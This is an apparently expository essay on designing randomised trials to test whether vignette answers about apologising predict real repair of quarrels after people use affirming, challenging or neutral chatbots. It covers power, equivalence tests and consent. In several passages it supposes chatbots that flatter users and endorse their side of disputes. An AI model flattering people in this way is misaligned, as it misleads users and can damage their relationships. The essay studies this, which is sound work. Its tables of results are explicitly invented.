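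Using several measurements also makes a surrogate less likely to mislead. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advert, which attracts clicks without making anyone want the product. A company that counted only clicks would think the advert had worked, but one that also measured time spent on the seller's website would probably notice the problem. Similarly, a chatbot could teach people to give contrite answers without changing their morals, and adding a paid choice to the vignettes might reveal this.

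Technology companies routinely make such predictions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions from 14 days of Netflix data led to the same conclusions as 63 days of data about 95% of the time, but identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that later proved successful. Netflix was predicting later behaviour from earlier behaviour of the same kind, which is much easier than predicting an apology from a rating.

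In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where experts from 15 online platforms agreed that effects rarely reverse over time. Changes to the quality of content were one exception. When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Flattery may be similar, because people like it immediately and any harm comes later.

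### A trial of the vignettes themselves

To test whether vignette answers predict conduct, researchers could recruit adults who use chatbots and have an unresolved quarrel with a friend, partner or relative. They would randomly assign participants to spend three months with an affirming, challenging or neutral AI, or in a group that agreed not to ask any AI for personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues compared four similar groups for three weeks, but did not test whether vignette answers predicted conduct.

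All participants would answer vignettes at the start, middle and end of the study. Researchers would use different quarrels each time, in random order, so that participants couldn't repeat their earlier answers. The vignettes should include Cheng and colleagues' questions about being in the right and being willing to repair the relationship, because much of the current debate depends on what those ratings mean.

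The trial would need several measures of conduct, since each misses something. Paid choices can be measured exactly, but they usually involve small sums and strangers. The friend or partner would report whether the participant had got in touch, apologised or behaved differently, without knowing which AI the participant had used. A friend or partner who is still angry may judge harshly. Participants would also record their attempts at repair, with the date of each call or message, which would capture attempts the other person ignored.

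Choosing people who have already quarrelled keeps the groups comparable. If researchers waited for new quarrels, the AI might affect who had one, and the people whose efforts at repair could be studied would then differ between the groups. Starting with an existing quarrel also lets independent judges hear both sides before the trial and decide who owes an apology. Researchers need that judgment because more apologies would not be an improvement if they came from people who had been bullied.

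The table shows two sets of invented results, in standard deviations, compared with the neutral AI.

| Group | Willingness to apologise in vignettes | Attempts at repair if vignettes work | Attempts at repair if vignettes mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming AI | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Challenging AI | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| No AI | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.10 |

If vignettes work, AI's effect on conduct in this example is always a third of its effect on vignette answers. Vignettes would exaggerate the effect on conduct, but researchers could still use them by dividing the results by three. The case for vignettes would be even stronger if, among people who gave the same answers, conduct did not depend on which AI they had used.

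If vignettes mislead, the challenging AI will improve people's answers to them but make people less likely to repair the quarrel, just as the heart drugs improved patients' heartbeats but increased deaths. A company that used vignettes to choose its chatbot would then choose the wrong one.

If neither answers nor conduct changed, the trial would not have tested the vignettes. Four groups provide only three independent comparisons, and answers and conduct could match across those by chance, so one trial of this kind could more easily show that vignettes are unreliable than that they are reliable.

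### How many people it would take

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, offers a rule for a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. Each group needs about:

n = 16 / d²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors, and a true effect 0.84 standard errors beyond it has an 80% chance of producing a significant result.

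A study needs 400 people per group to detect an effect of d = 0.2, about the size of the main findings in the three-week trial. But those findings came from questionnaires, and behavior may change less than answers do. If it changes only a quarter as much, the effect is d = 0.05 and the study needs 6,400 people per group.

These numbers apply if everyone uses the AI they are given. If researchers can only encourage people to use it, and encouragement raises the share who do by 30 percentage points, the average effect across the group is 0.3 × d, and the study needs about 11 times as many people (1/0.3²). If a fifth of participants then drop out, roughly the share that Velez and colleagues lost in eight weeks, the study has to start with a quarter more people.

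| Effect (d) | Everyone uses the assigned AI | With 20% dropout | Encouragement changes use by 30 points | With 20% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 500 | 4,400 | 5,600 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 17,800 | 22,200 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 8,000 | 71,100 | 88,900 |

With four groups, the most demanding version needs about 356,000 people, all with an unresolved quarrel.

The factor of 11 can be too pessimistic. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* explains that researchers lose less power if the people who accept a treatment are the ones it affects most. That may be true of a flattering AI, if people who crave approval are keenest to use it and easiest to sway. The opposite could be true of a challenging AI, since the people who most need to hear that they were wrong may be the first to stop using it.

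### Cheaper designs

Researchers could learn from the changes companies already make to how their chatbots give advice. If a company released a new version to some users two months before others, researchers could compare how conduct changed in each group. They would have to assume that, without the new version, both groups would have changed by the same amount. That assumption is safe if the company chooses the order at random, but not if it starts with its most enthusiastic users. The company also can't change much else in those two months, or researchers won't know which change affected conduct.

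Companies sometimes withdraw a model suddenly. If researchers had already been following its users and people whose chatbot stayed the same, they could compare how the two groups changed. They would again have to assume that the groups would otherwise have changed alike, and also that losing the model affects people only by changing the advice they get. The second assumption is doubtful, because someone who was attached to a chatbot might be upset at losing it and treat friends worse for that reason.

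Several laboratories could instead run the same preregistered trial. Ten laboratories, each with 640 people per group, would together reach the 6,400 per group needed to detect an effect of 0.05. They would share the total cost rather than reduce it, and they wouldn't need help from a company's product team. To pool the results, researchers must assume that every laboratory gives the same treatment and measures the same conduct, and that the effects are similar enough for an average to be meaningful.

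This design would also supply many more pairs of effects for checking whether changes in answers predict changes in conduct. But Sigerson and colleagues warn that the two effects can seem related even if the AI did nothing. If one laboratory's affirming group happens to include unusually forgiving people, they will both give kinder answers and make more attempts at repair. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly splitting each laboratory's participants in two, then estimating the effect on answers from one half and the effect on conduct from the other.

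### Deciding in advance what would matter

No trial can show that an AI has exactly zero effect on conduct, but an equivalence test, like the one Suri and colleagues used on obedience, can show that the effect is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the procedure. Researchers choose a smallest effect of interest in advance, such as 0.05, and then test whether the true effect lies between −0.05 and +0.05. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval has to fall inside those limits. For example:

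- −0.02 to 0.03: any effect is too small to matter
- 0.01 to 0.04: there is an effect, but it is too small to matter
- −0.02 to 0.09: the trial can't tell, and needs more people

To discredit vignettes by showing that answers change and conduct doesn't, researchers would need a result like the first or second of these.

Choosing the limit is harder than running the test. Lakens describes a study which reported that seeing organic food makes people's moral judgments much harsher (d = 0.81). A replication with 184 people could rule out an effect of 0.48. The replicators chose that limit because the original study would probably have missed anything smaller. This is a fair way to judge the original study, but it doesn't show which effects are important. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* found no practical reason to choose one limit over another and settled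 on 0.10.

Medicine has a better method, which is to find the smallest change that people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* notes that people with back pain start to say they feel "slightly better" when their pain rating falls by 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Researchers could similarly ask friends and partners how much someone's conduct has to change before they notice.

Another method is to compare costs and benefits. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a network of researchers who run trials of social programmes, suggests using the smallest improvement that would make a programme worth its cost. Suppose that making a chatbot more balanced would cost £1 million a year, that users bring it 500,000 quarrels a year, and that a policymaker values each extra attempt at repair at £100. The change would be worth its cost if it led to 10,000 more attempts a year, or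 2 for every 100 quarrels. If people try to repair about half their quarrels anyway, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the effect size d is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04.

An equivalence test needs about 17/d² people in each group if the true effect is zero, so this trial would need roughly 10,700 per group, plus more to allow for dropout and partial use. The £100 figure is a judgment about what friendships are worth, which statisticians can't make for us. Whoever chooses the figure should publish it before the results arrive, because afterwards they could easily pick one that gave the answer they wanted.

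### Consent and access

People can consent to such a trial without knowing which AI they will get. Researchers would tell them that the AI might agree too readily or criticise them unfairly, and that they could leave at any time. The friend or partner would have to consent separately, and neither person should see the other's reports. Two people who both agree to take part are probably on better terms than most people who have quarrelled, so the results might not apply to the most bitter disputes.

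The affirming AI should be no more flattering than chatbots people can already use. Researchers should exclude anyone who is afraid of the other person, because a challenging AI might press a victim of abuse to apologise. An independent committee should review the results during the trial and be able to end any part of it early, as the organisers of the heart trial did when they stopped the encainide and flecainide parts.

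Researchers could run the trial on their own chatbot, built on a company's model, but many participants would probably keep using their usual one. If a developer let researchers vary the advice inside the chatbot that people already use, far more participants would get their assigned version. For an effect of 0.05, the number of participants needed in each group could fall from about 88,900 towards 8,000.

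Large online companies have the technical means to run this trial. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and at least seven platforms have tested single features for three months or longer. An AI developer would also have to keep the model unchanged for three months, or record every change. It would have to tell researchers how often each participant asked for personal advice, which it could do without sharing transcripts. It would also have to agree at the start to let researchers publish whatever they found, even if they found that its ordinary chatbot made people less likely to apologise.
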